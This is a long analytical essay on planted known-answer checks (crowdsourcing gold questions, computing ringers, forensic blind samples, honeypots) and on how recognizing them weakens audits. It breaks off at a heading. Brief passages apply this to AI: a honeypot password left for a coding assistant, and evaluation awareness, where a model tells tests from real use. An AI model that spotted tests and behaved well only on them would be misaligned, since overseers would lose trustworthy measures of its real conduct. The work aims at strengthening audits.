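# Planted Checks That Can Be Recognized: How Known-Answer Auditing Fails and How to Repair It

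## What planted checks are and why they must not be recognized

A planted check is a task whose correct answer the supervisor already knows, placed among real tasks to test whoever does the work. Suppose a company wants to know which of its street photographs show a pedestrian. It hires workers online and sends each a batch of 1,000. The company's staff have already carefully labeled 50 photographs in every batch. The workers do not know which 50, and the company pays only those who get all 50 right. It accepts the other 950 answers without checking them. The *audit rate*, the share of all tasks that are planted checks, is 5% here.

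Planted checks are attractive because they are cheap. To verify the other 950 answers directly, the company would have to redo the work it hired people to do. It could give each photograph to several workers and compare their answers, but that multiplies the wage bill. (Appen, which runs a labeling platform, recommends three judgments per item in its help pages, in addition to test questions.) The company can hardly skip checking, either. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of work farmed out through open calls on the internet, points out that workers' skills and motives are unknown and that the platforms defend poorly against cheating.

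Fifty checks catch a good deal of careless work if the worker cannot recognize them. Suppose a worker answers correctly when trying but submits junk on one task in ten, chosen at random. If the junk answers are always wrong, the chance of passing all 50 checks is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about one in 200. If the worker tosses a coin on those tasks instead, half the guesses are right and the chance rises to about one in 13. But a worker who can recognize every check can do those 50 tasks carefully, make up the other 950 answers, and still collect full pay.

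Few supervisors demand a perfect score, because an honest worker who is right 98% of the time would pass all 50 checks only about 36% of the time. Appen recommends a minimum of 70% on its test questions. But on yes-or-no questions, a worker who does two tasks in five properly and guesses the rest will average 70%.

### The main forms

Several trades use planted checks, each under its own name. In paid labeling work, they are called *gold questions*. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues describe a still familiar way of using them with workers who judge whether search results are relevant. The workers first go through a training period, and afterwards items with predefined answers appear among the real ones at irregular points.

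In outsourced computing, a planted check is called a *ringer*. The work is often a search, in which the supervisor gives each participant a range of inputs and asks which of them, if any, a certain function maps to a certain output. Nearly every participant will find nothing, so one who does no work can report "nothing found" and almost always be right. To catch this, *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposes that the supervisor compute the function on a few secret inputs and ask the participant to find those inputs too.

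Crime laboratories use *blind samples*, planted checks that go through the laboratory as if they were ordinary cases. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes them as fake evidence with a known correct classification. The best-documented program is at the Houston Forensic Science Center, described by Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. For a drunk-driving case, staff of a separate quality division buy vials of blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and submit the vials in a police collection kit under an invented name. The analyst passes if the true concentration falls within the measurement uncertainty of the reported one. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for blind samples equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework, which came to 30 drug cases a month but only one firearms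 case.

A *honeypot* is a planted opportunity to misbehave, made to look real. A company that wants to know whether a coding assistant stays within its permissions might leave a working password in a file where the assistant will find it. The known answer here is the correct behavior, which is to leave the password alone. Developers of language models also use test suites, which are fixed collections of tasks with known answers or scored behavior. They usually run a whole suite before release instead of scattering its items among customers' requests. But they run it to predict what the model will do for customers, so it matters just as much whether the model can tell test items from real requests.

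All these forms assume that the supervisor knows the answer, but supervisors are sometimes wrong. In Houston an analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a blind sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right. The quality staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it. In other work, most questions have no clearly correct answer. One example is comparing pairs of chatbot replies to produce training data, which Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They conclude that a gold question should have a highly certain answer and a format that resembles that of ordinary questions. These requirements conflict somewhat, because if most comparisons are a matter of taste, one with an obvious winner is already a little unusual.

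### From the checks to the rest

In every trade, the supervisor treats the checks as a sample of a worker's answers. If a worker gets 48 of 50 checks right, the supervisor infers that about 96% of the other answers are probably right too.

Liu and colleagues build that inference into a small model. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents the annotator's commitment. In one version of the model, the annotator judges each pair properly with probability θ and otherwise picks a reply at random. The company cannot observe θ, so it estimates θ from the answers to the gold questions and pays accordingly. The estimate is informative about the ordinary questions only because the same θ applies to both. An annotator who can recognize the gold questions can choose a high θ for them and a low θ for the rest, and the company's estimate will then track the high one.

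The inference therefore holds only if the checks are about as hard as the real tasks and the participant treats both alike.

Even a check that nobody recognizes can mislead if it is too easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines the commercial tests in which firearms examiners decide whether two bullets came from the same gun. Error rates on these tests are generally 1% or less, and lawyers cite those rates in court. But the tests are usually easy for a competent examiner, and the president of a major provider has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier still. Scurich and Albright compare such a test to the calibration of an instrument, because an instrument that fails calibration cannot be trusted, but one that passes may still give wrong readings in the field.

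A supervisor can count on a participant to treat checks and real tasks alike if the participant cannot tell them apart, or can tell them apart but does not act on the difference. The first assurance is much stronger, because the supervisor can test how well the checks are disguised and improve the disguise. The second depends on the participant's motives, which may change with pay or workload.

Crime laboratories show what may happen when checks are not disguised. Accreditation requires them to test their analysts' proficiency regularly, and most of these tests are "open". As *Blind testing in firearms* explains, the analysts do not know the result in advance but do know that they are taking a test. In a 1977 national study, laboratories received both open tests and blind samples that resembled routine submissions. Hundl and colleagues report that false positives and false negatives were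 both more frequent on the blind samples. This is what one would expect if analysts perform better when they know they are being tested, but the evidence predates much of today's instrumentation, and the two sets of samples may have differed in more than their concealment.

### Deterrence and measurement

Planted checks do two jobs. They deter participants from bad work by making it risky, and they measure how good the work is. Daniel and colleagues make much the same distinction between *assessment*, which measures quality, and *assurance*, which means acting to raise it, while Liu and colleagues divide the company's problem into monitoring quality and designing payment. One job can matter without the other. The weaker of Mironov's schemes only deters cheating, by making it unprofitable, and a supervisor who has achieved that may not care exactly how much each participant did. A court, by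 contrast, needs checks to measure the error rate. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law article named after the ruling that governs when American federal judges admit expert testimony, argues that nobody can say what a piece of forensic evidence is worth without knowing how often the process behind it goes wrong.

Recognition damages the two jobs differently. Deterrence depends on participants doubting whether the task at hand is real, because a would-be cheat wants to be confident of that before skipping it. Suppose a worker recognizes 20 of the 50 checks and cannot classify anything else. Thirty checks remain hidden among the other 980 tasks, and the worker may well decide that skipping is not worth the risk. If that risk is not enough to deter the worker, the company can add checks or raise the penalty. A worker who mistakes a real task for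 a check will also do it carefully, which helps the company. The next section calculates how much recognition an audit can withstand.

Measurement is more fragile. If the same worker recognizes 20 of the 50 checks, answers all 20 correctly, and gets 80% right on everything else, the score is 44 out of 50, or 88%, even though the work outside those 20 tasks is only 80% accurate. Adding more checks of the same kind does not help, since a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A heavier penalty may well make this worse by giving the worker more reason to take special care over anything that looks planted.

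The supervisor also cannot correct for recognition by lowering the score, because recognition sometimes lowers scores itself. In 2023 a commercial test asked firearms examiners whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a known bullet. None did. Excluding one bullet that was easy to rule out, about 19% of the answers were false matches, and 22% of the examiners made at least one. An inquiry by the examiners' professional association found that some had assumed a test must contain a match, so knowing that they were being tested made them do worse. The inquiry also found other causes, such as some examiners misunderstanding their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results. Scurich and Albright suspect that the expectation of a match is, if anything, stronger in real cases, where the police send in a bullet together with a suspect's gun. It is therefore unclear whether this test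 overstated or understated the errors in casework.

A secret audit deters nobody, but a supervisor can announce the program and still hide the individual checks. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) did this when it said publicly that analysts in five of its sections do not know whether they have a real case or a test. An analyst who regards every case as a possible test has no reason to take more care with the tests, so the test results also describe the analyst's work on real cases for as long as the program lasts.

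Checks can also teach workers, and they don't need to be hidden to do that. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports on a task in which workers drew boxes around objects in images. Of the general best practices the researchers tried, only openly marked gold questions, which told workers from time to time how accurate they were, improved the work. Appen's platform likewise shows workers the reason when they miss a test question. This teaches them something, but it also reveals that the question is a check, and they may remember it if they see it again.

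### Recognizing, knowing and acting

The claim that a participant "saw through" an audit is ambiguous. The participant may have recognized that a task was a check, known its answer beforehand, or behaved differently because of the check. Any of these can occur without the others.

Recognizing a check is different from knowing its answer, and either can happen without the other. In an open proficiency test, the analyst knows that the sample is a test but still has to work out what is in it. Conversely, a worker who saw the same photograph in last month's batch may recall the label without suspecting why the photograph has returned. A language model whose training data included a test question and its answer may likewise repeat the answer with no sign of recognizing the question as a test. The worker's and the model's scores then reflect memory rather than present effort. Fresh questions fix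 that problem, but they don't prevent recognition if they are as conspicuous as the old ones.

By the end of 2018 the Houston laboratory had completed 901 blind cases, all with satisfactory results, and analysts had identified 51 of them as planted. These figures don't show whether recognition did any harm. The other 850 cases were satisfactory too, so the recognized ones could not have had better results, and any extra care they received would not show up in a result recorded only as satisfactory or not. The 51 are also only the cases that analysts reported. The laboratory encouraged them to speak up, with a coffee-shop gift card for a correct identification and a one-dollar penalty for a wrong one, but an analyst with only a suspicion might well have kept quiet.

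Behavior can also change when nobody has recognized a planted check. Analysts who know only that a blind program exists may take more care all year, which is how deterrence is supposed to work.

A supervisor who finds that participants can pick out the checks can no longer be sure that the past scores are right, and the audit now depends on the participants' good will. But this finding alone doesn't show that anyone cheated or that the scores are wrong. The same caution applies to language models. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. The term covers only recognition, and finding out whether the model then behaves differently takes a different kind of experiment.

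## Working out how much recognition an audit can bear

For the worker who recognizes 20 of the 50 checks in a batch of 1,000 photographs, each of the other 980 tasks has about a 3.1% chance of being a check, instead of 5%. Whether that chance is high enough to keep the worker honest depends on how much the worker gains by skipping a task and loses by failing a check.

A simple model is enough to work this out. Let p be the audit rate, g the gain from skipping a task (the time saved, expressed in money), and L the loss if the skipped task was a check. L may include withheld pay, a fine and future work. If the participant cannot tell checks from real tasks, skipping one costs pL on average, so it pays whenever g is greater than pL. To make it unprofitable, the supervisor needs

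L > g / p

This is the *deterrence condition*. At an audit rate of 5%, L must exceed 20g. If skipping a photograph saves two cents' worth of time, failing a check has to cost more than 40 cents.

The same inequality appears in other studies of inspection. In the standard "inspection game", described by Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, crime is no longer worthwhile once the inspection rate exceeds the gain from crime divided by the penalty. In *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008) consider a boss who pays contractors for each computation and fines them for wrong results. If a cheat is caught with probability p, the fine must be at least (1−p)/p times the reward. When p is 5%, that is 19 times the reward, and because the cheat also forfeits the reward, the total loss is at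 least 20 times the reward. In *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017) let workers choose how careful to be, not just whether to work. The minimum probability of checking is again a gain divided by a penalty, but the gain is now the effort a worker saves by tolerating slightly more errors.

### Adding recognition

A *recognizer* is any rule or judgment that sorts tasks into "looks planted" and "looks real". Let t be the share of checks that look planted to the participant, and f the share of real tasks that do. A perfect recognizer has t = 1 and f = 0.

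Suppose t is 0.8 and f is 0.2. In the batch of 1,000, 40 of the 50 checks look planted and 10 look real. Of the 950 real tasks, 190 look planted and 760 look real. The participant therefore sees 770 tasks that look real, and only 10 of them, or 1.3%, are checks. Skipping one of those tasks is worthwhile unless L exceeds 77g.

In general, a task that looks real is a check with probability

p(1−t) / [p(1−t) + (1−p)(1−f)]

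and skipping it pays when g exceeds that probability times L. Rearranged, the deterrence condition becomes

L/g > 1 + [(1−p)/p] × [(1−f)/(1−t)]

The first bracket depends only on the audit rate and equals 19 when p is 5%. The second accounts for recognition. It equals 1 when the participant cannot tell the tasks apart and grows without limit as t approaches 1. For the worker who recognizes 20 of 50 checks and mistakes no real task for a check, it is 1/0.6, so L must exceed about 33g.

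The table shows how quickly this deteriorates at an audit rate of 5%. The fifth column assumes that every skipped check counts as a failure. The last column gives the audit rate needed to restore deterrence if the supervisor could not raise L above 20g.

| t | f | Chance that a task that looks real is a check | L must exceed | Chance of skipping 100 such tasks uncaught | Audit rate needed at L = 20g |
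|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 20g | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.3% | 77g | 27% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.06% | about 1,800g | 95% | 83% |
| 1 | below 1 | 0 | no loss is enough | 100% | no rate is enough |

The audit fails in the last row because a task that looks real is certain to be real, so the participant can skip it however large the penalty is. The third row is nearly as bad in practice. An audit rate of 83% means five checks for every real task, so the supervisor would mostly be getting answers it already has.

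Mild recognition, by contrast, weakens deterrence only slightly. If the Houston analysts recognized only the 51 of 901 blind cases they identified, and never suspected a real case of being a blind one, the required loss would rise only from 20g to about 21g.

*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) studies a close parallel in computer security, a network in which some machines are honeypots and an attacker has an imperfect detector for them. In its example, the attacker gains 15 by breaking into a real machine and loses 22 by attacking a honeypot. Without a detector, the attacker gives up once honeypots make up about 40% of the network. The deterrence condition gives the same figure, because hitting a honeypot leaves the attacker 37 worse off than hitting a real machine, and 15/37 is about 40%. One detector in the paper flags 80% of disguised honeypots and 50% of real machines. With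 those rates, the formula above gives a required honeypot share of about 63%, provided the defender presents every machine as an ordinary one.

Pawlick and Zhu also note that a detector is useless to the attacker when its true-positive and false-positive rates are equal (t = f here). *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), which uses a similar detector, requires the true-positive rate to be at least as high as the false-positive rate. This requirement loses no generality, since a participant whose guesses are worse than chance can reverse them.

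### When recognition helps the supervisor

Pawlick and Zhu were surprised to find that a defender sometimes does better when the attacker can detect honeypots. The arithmetic of planted checks shows one way this can happen.

Suppose L is only 10g. Without recognition, the participant does best to skip everything, because the average loss from skipping a task is half of g. Now suppose the participant can recognize checks, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Of the 230 tasks that look planted, 40 are checks, or about 17%. The average loss from skipping one of the 230 is 1.7g, so the participant does them all properly, including 190 real tasks that would otherwise have been skipped.

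This happens when L lies between about 6g and 20g. Between 20g and 77g, recognition has the opposite effect, and a participant who would otherwise have done everything skips the 760 real tasks that look real. Outside these ranges recognition changes nothing, because the participant would skip everything or do everything with or without it.

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, reaches a similar conclusion about speeding. If police are few, it is better to tell drivers which roads are patrolled, since that at least stops speeding there. If police are plentiful or fines are high, keeping the locations secret makes drivers obey the law everywhere. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that intermittent bursts of surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police, and find support for the theory in Belgian traffic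 data.

A supervisor could do something similar. If L is 20g and the budget covers checks on only 1% of tasks, spreading the checks evenly deters nobody. Checking 6% of the tasks in one batch out of every six, and telling workers which batch, makes skipping unprofitable in that batch. Workers will still skip tasks in the other five, though, and their scores on the audited batch won't measure their work on those.

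### Limits on the penalty

Under the formula, the supervisor can compensate for recognition by raising L, but L usually has a ceiling. In the scheme of Belenkiy and colleagues, the boss gives no job to a contractor who could not pay the fine, so a high ratio of fine to reward keeps contractors out. If L is 1,800g, as in the table, a newcomer might need savings worth about 1,800 jobs before getting the first one.

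Volunteers who donate their computers' idle time have no wages to lose. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta has the supervisor discard everything a caught volunteer has submitted and ban the volunteer from returning. With that penalty, the maximum share of bad results a saboteur can slip through is roughly inversely proportional to the spot-check rate. If recognition cuts the effective rate from 5% to 1.3%, that maximum rises nearly fourfold. If banned volunteers can rejoin under new names, the ban does little to deter them.

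The calculation also changes when the worker can lose the pay only once. The photograph company pays for the batch only if the worker gets all 50 checks right, so after the first failure, the worker loses nothing by skipping more tasks. The gain from skipping grows steadily with each task skipped, whereas the chance of getting caught rises fast at first and then levels off. So a worker who cares only about average earnings does best to skip either nothing or everything that looks real.

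The second plan succeeds if all 50 checks look planted, which has probability t^50 if the worker recognizes each check independently. That is about one in 70,000 at t = 0.8, 8% at 0.95, and 61% at 0.99. With t = 0.99 and f = 0.05, the worker does about 97 tasks out of 1,000 and has a 61% chance of being paid for the whole batch.

### What the simple model leaves out

A participant who skips a check may still pass it by guessing right. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for this by giving an inspected offender some chance of escape. In an auditing example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, so each audit has only a 32% chance of catching any given fault. Three annual audits raise that chance to 69%.

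For planted checks, we must divide the required loss by the chance that a careless answer is wrong. If 90% of the photographs, and 90% of the checks among them, show no pedestrian, a worker who always answers "no" fails one check in ten. L must then exceed 200g without recognition and 770g with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Belenkiy and colleagues deal with guessing by requiring contractors to submit a short digital fingerprint of all their intermediate steps, which is practically impossible to guess.

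The model also assumes that the participant cares only about the average outcome. Liu and colleagues observe that a single gold question would be enough for such an annotator, and assume instead that annotators dislike risk and that pay stays within limits. A smaller L than the formula requires will deter a participant who dislikes risk, so the table is somewhat pessimistic for such people, but not for those who underestimate the audit rate.

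Finally, the model assumes a fixed audit rate. In the inspection game, the inspector is also a player and prefers not to inspect when crime is rare. Ishikawa and Fontanari call it a paradox that the equilibrium crime rate depends on the cost of inspection and the inspector's reward for a catch, but not on the penalty. A heavier penalty leads inspectors to inspect less often, until crime is as worthwhile as before. They show that heavy penalties can still reduce crime when inspectors and citizens in finite populations copy their more successful peers, but not when inspectors are extremely rare.

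A supervisor can avoid the paradox by committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even when everyone seems honest. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that if the inspector can commit, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. A worker who knows that every batch holds exactly 50 checks, and has already spotted 50, knows that none remain and can safely skip the rest of the batch, so it is better to vary the number.

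### A limit on every recognizer

A supervisor might want to know how good the best possible recognizer is, since participants may be cleverer than anyone who tests the disguise. This depends on how much planted checks and ordinary tasks differ in ways the participant can observe.

A task's observable features include its wording, length, file name and time of arrival. For each combination x of these features, let P(x) be the share of checks that have it and Q(x) the share of real tasks that have it. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all combinations. It is 0 if every combination is equally common among checks and real tasks, and 1 if no combination occurs in both.

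Suppose the only visible difference between photographs is which of three cameras took them.

| Camera | Share of checks | Share of real tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | +30 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 50% | −30 points |

The absolute differences add up to 60 points, so the distance is 0.3.

No recognizer can make t − f larger than this distance. If a recognizer labels certain combinations "looks planted", t is the sum of P(x) over those combinations and f is the sum of Q(x) over them, so t − f is the sum of P(x) − Q(x). That sum is largest when the recognizer labels every combination that is more common among checks and none that is more common among real tasks. Call this largest value D. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the total amount by which P exceeds Q equals the total amount by which Q exceeds P. Both totals are D, so the absolute differences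 add up to 2D, and the distance, which is half that sum, is D. A recognizer that sometimes labels at random multiplies each difference by a weight between 0 and 1, so its sum cannot exceed D either.

Large-scale cheating therefore stays risky when D is small. A participant who skips a share s of the real tasks must also skip at least a share s − D of the checks. If D is 0.1, a participant who skips half of the 950 real tasks must expect to skip at least 20 of the 50 checks. But the bound still allows a participant to skip up to 10% of the real tasks, or 95, with no risk.

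The bound is hard to use because the supervisor rarely knows D. The supervisor can build and test a recognizer, and its t − f is a lower bound on D, apart from sampling error. If the recognizer fails, D may still be large, because a different recognizer might succeed. D also covers everything participants can observe, including what they learn from each other. de Alfaro and colleagues point out that workers can compare their assignments and infer that the tasks they have in common are the gold questions. Students who grade each other's homework can do this by chatting about a memorable submission. Participants may therefore easily recognize a gold question even if it looks like any other task on its own.

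### Why the average is not what matters

Even an exact value of D would not be enough to tell whether an audit deters skipping. In the camera example, a worker who treats only camera A's photographs as planted has t = 0.5 and f = 0.2, and L must exceed about 31g. A worker who also treats camera B's as planted has t = 0.8 and f = 0.5, so t − f is still 0.3, but L must exceed about 49g because this worker skips only photographs from camera C, where checks are scarcest.

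In the first of two extreme cases, half the checks have an old style of file name that no real task has, and the other half look exactly like real tasks. The worker recognizes 25 checks with certainty, and the other 25 remain hidden among the 950 real tasks. L must now exceed 39g instead of 20g, so the audit is about half as strong. The supervisor can repair it by adding well-hidden checks or roughly doubling the penalty.

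In the second case, the company's staff took all the checks from daytime photographs because those are easier to label, while half the real photographs were taken at night. No check can be identified with certainty, but every night photograph is certainly real, so the worker can skip all 475 without risk. Neither a penalty of any size nor more daytime checks will prevent that. The daytime photographs are better protected than they need to be, since 50 of the 525 are checks and L need only exceed 10.5g there.

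The usual averages are the same in both cases, even though one audit is weakened and the other leaves half the work unprotected. The total variation distance is 0.5 in both. AUROC, the probability that a recognizer ranks a random check as more test-like than a random real task (counting ties as half), is 0.75 in both, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Recognizable checks therefore threaten deterrence less than recognizable real work does. The supervisor wastes money on a check that everyone recognizes, but in effect leaves real work unaudited when nobody could mistake it for a check.

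The deterrence condition has to hold separately for every kind of real task x:

L/g > 1 + [(1−p)/p] × [Q(x)/P(x)]

If P(x) is zero for some kind of real task, the right-hand side is infinite. Every kind of real task therefore needs a planted counterpart, though the proportions can differ. Suppose L is 50g and half of the real photographs were taken at night. At least 10 of the 50 checks must then be night photographs, since 10 checks among 485 night photographs require L to exceed 48.5g, while nine would require L to be more than 50g.

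Some real tasks can be safe to falsify even when the supervisor checks every task by giving it to two workers and comparing their answers. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) calculates that if 5% of the workers collude, both copies of a task go to members of the group in 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%). The colluders can find those tasks by comparing notes and return the same false answer with no chance of detection. The paper proposes sending out the second copy later, so that a cheat must decide whether to falsify the first before knowing who will get the second. A supervisor who chooses which tasks to verify only after the work is in relies on the same principle.

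### Correcting a score

For measurement, the asymmetry does not protect the supervisor, because every recognized check can distort the score. Suppose a participant passes 98 of 100 checks and always passes those it recognizes. If it recognized 60, both failures fell among the other 40, and its score on those is 38 out of 40, or 95%. If it recognized 90, its score on the rest is 8 out of 10, or 80%. In general, if S is the raw score and r the share of checks recognized, the score on the unrecognized checks is

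(S − r) / (1 − r)

The error rate may thus be one in five even when the score is 98%. The corrected score is also much less certain, because it is based on fewer checks. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 93% to 99% for 98 out of 100, from about 84% to 99% for 38 out of 40, and from 49% to 94% for 8 out of 10. Adding checks will narrow the interval only if some of the new ones go unrecognized.

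The usual methods for estimating quality do not make this correction. In a thesis on checking information from unreliable sources, Staab mixes real requests with "challenges" whose answers the requester knows, and calculates how many of the real replies are probably wrong. If there are ten of each and the source gets three challenges wrong, the chance that exactly three real replies are wrong is only about 20%, so even a perfectly hidden audit of this size leaves much uncertainty. The calculation assumes that errors fall at random among challenges and real requests, which is true only if the source cannot tell them apart. Watanabe and Fukushi (2010), in *Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing*, warn that without this assumption the usual methods can almost never guarantee correct results. They propose a more general formula that allows for participants who may recognize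 a check.

If the supervisor knows *which* checks the participant recognized, it can correct the score by leaving them out. This works whether or not the participant took extra care over the recognized checks, as long as the remaining ones resemble the real tasks in difficulty. If the supervisor knows only *how many* were recognized, it needs the formula, which assumes that the participant passed them all. A participant who treated every task alike may have failed some recognized checks too, and the formula would then underestimate the quality of its other work.

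The corrected score also describes only work that looks real to the participant. If f is 0.2, the participant mistakes a fifth of the real tasks for checks and does those carefully as well. If it gets all of that fifth right and 80% of the rest, its overall accuracy on real work is 84%. Estimating quality therefore requires measuring both t and f for the participants being audited, whether they are people or language models. A supervisor who has only the raw score of 98% cannot rule out that the participant recognized 98 checks and failed the other two.

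## Finding what gives a planted check away

Before improving the disguise, the supervisor has to find the differences participants can see between checks and real tasks. The supervisor lists every task sent out over some period, marks the checks, and compares them with the real tasks on each thing a participant could see, such as wording, length, file name, sender, hour of arrival and place in the batch. Asking participants what they noticed also helps, but some will keep quiet, and participants may later notice differences they have missed so far.

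The comparison is imprecise when there are few checks. If half of the real tasks have some feature, the share among 50 randomly chosen checks can easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. An auditor who compares 20 features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm, even if the checks are a random sample. It is therefore better to pool the checks from several months and to start with the differences that have caused trouble elsewhere.

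### Distribution

Supervisors choose checks from the tasks whose answers they are certain of. These tend to be the easy tasks, such as those with sharp photographs or plainly worded questions.

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with comparisons of chatbot replies. They require golden questions to have answers that are certain, use a familiar format, and follow the same distribution as the other questions. The answers must be certain because if careful annotators split evenly on a question, an auditor can't use it to tell a thoughtful answer from a random guess.

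Their selection method makes the answers more certain, but the golden questions no longer match the ordinary ones in difficulty. It uses a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. If the model gives the first reply a probability p of winning, its certainty is 2 × |p − 1/2|, which is 0 when p is 1/2 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. The company ranks all its comparisons by this score and takes the top ones as golden questions. Their answers are fairly reliable. In most of the six datasets the researchers tried, the model's prediction matched the human label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons. The golden questions also have the same format as the ordinary ones, because both come from the same data. But every golden question is now clearer than every ordinary one, at least by the model's score, so an annotator who finds a comparison hard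 can infer that it is probably not a golden question. The researchers suggest that experts filter the candidates further, which makes the answers more reliable but cannot restore the hard questions that the ranking left out.

The hard comparisons are then as unprotected as the night photographs were, and they also take the longest. If a hard comparison takes three minutes and an easy one takes 30 seconds, skipping the hard one saves six times as much time, and the risk of failing a check is close to zero. The audit mainly protects the easy comparisons, which participants would probably have done well anyway.

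To look for this cue, the auditor needs a measure of difficulty that also works for real tasks, whose answers nobody knows. The auditor can then sort the real tasks into five equal groups from easiest to hardest and count the checks that match each group's difficulty. If 50 checks were a random sample of the real tasks, the chance of finding none in the hardest fifth would be 0.8 to the fiftieth power, or about one in 70,000. Finding no checks in that group therefore means that the selection method excludes hard tasks.

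Working time and agreement between workers are convenient measures of difficulty, but both depend on how workers behave. If workers already rush tasks that look real, the real tasks will show short working times, which makes them look easy, and low agreement, which makes them look hard. A difficulty score from a model avoids this problem, as do new judgments by the supervisor's own staff on a few hundred real and planted tasks.

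### Content and format

The best-documented example of content giving checks away comes from the Netherlands. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) describes 21 invented cases that the police sent to the national forensic institute in 2015 and 2016, while its firearms examiners handled 779 real ones. Each test consisted of fired cartridge cases, the metal shells that a pistol ejects. The examiners had to work out how many guns had fired the shells and which shells came from the same gun. They knew that tests might come from any source, and after each case they filled in a questionnaire on whether they thought it was a test, and why.

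The examiners spotted three of the 21 tests and mistook eight real cases for tests. In all three, they pointed out that the shells came from different pistols of the same type. Real requests rarely contain this combination, but testers want it because an examiner can make a false match only if at least two similar guns are involved. In two of the tests, the examiners also mentioned unusual brands of ammunition.

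According to the list of test materials, 12 of the 21 tests contained the same clue, shells from two or more pistols of the same type, so the examiners failed to recognize nine tests that had it. An auditor who relied on the questionnaires alone would underestimate how much the tests differed from ordinary work.

Recognizing three of the 21 tests has little effect on deterrence. With 21 tests among 800 cases, it raises the required loss from about 38g to about 44g. It affects measurement more, because the recognized tests were among the most informative. One contained shells from seven pistols, and together the three accounted for nine of the 22 conclusions in which the right answer was "different guns". The examiners got all 53 conclusions right, from which Kerkhoff and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of zero to 6.8%. Without the recognized tests, 39 conclusions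 remain and the upper limit rises to about 9%. Only 13 of those 39 could have been false matches, so the same method gives an upper limit of about 23% for the false-match rate.

In the questionnaires, the examiners also said they believed that 382 of the 779 real cases were real, most often because there was a victim or because the case came from a Caribbean island or a foreign country. Another common reason was that the police had also requested other examinations, such as DNA tests. The planted tests imitated minor incidents such as vandalism, with no victim or suspect. Any case with a victim was therefore certain to be real, and no penalty for failing a test could have deterred an examiner who wanted to skip steps on it.

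Two precautions reduced this danger. The laboratory kept the written case information in a sealed envelope until the examiner had reached a conclusion, and many of the examiners' reasons therefore rested on facts they learned only afterwards. The police also submitted eight of the tests as if they came from the Caribbean islands of Bonaire and St. Maarten, with a mock signed invoice for St. Maarten, which pays for its examinations. The examiners took seven tests for real cases, all because of their supposed Caribbean origin. Kerkhoff and colleagues expect the trick not to work again in their laboratory now that the examiners can read about it.

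Real work can look strange too. Examiners mistook eight real cases for tests, and for five of them they cited an odd case description. A supervisor who removes everything odd from the checks may therefore make them recognizable because they look tidier than real work.

An analyst sees more than the evidence. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that ordinary proficiency tests differ from casework in their packaging, paperwork and distribution. Before analyzing any data, an auditor should therefore open a few checks and a few real tasks side by side, exactly as they reach the participant. Comparing only the records in the supervisor's database would miss a vendor's label on the box.

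When software assembles the checks, it is worth examining how the parts fit together, because parts that look realistic separately may not look realistic when combined. Many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a prerecorded image of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) says that screeners must not be able to find the planted items just by looking for visual flaws. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes several such flaws. The planted item may seem to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lie at 45 degrees in a bag where everything else is neatly packed. Raters saw either a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario in about a third of the planted images.

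A single sentence can give a planted check away. Liu and colleagues paid 90 annotators to choose the safer of two replies in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. For half of the annotators, the golden questions included a line identifying them as attention checks and specifying which reply to select. The other half saw the same questions without it. Annotators in both groups earned a bonus if they got both golden questions right.

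The unmarked questions separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better than the marked questions did. Annotators who passed the unmarked questions averaged 92.2% on the other seven comparisons, against 81.1% for those who failed. With the marked questions, the averages were 90.3% and 83.3%.

This is weak evidence about recognition. The gaps differ by only four percentage points, while a single answer changes an annotator's score by 14 points. The two versions also tested different skills, since the marked questions only required annotators to read and follow the line. One line told annotators to select a reply explaining how to humiliate a former partner online, though the task was to choose the safer reply. The experiment could not test whether having a clear answer gives golden questions away, because the researchers chose ordinary questions that also had clear answers.

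### Repetition

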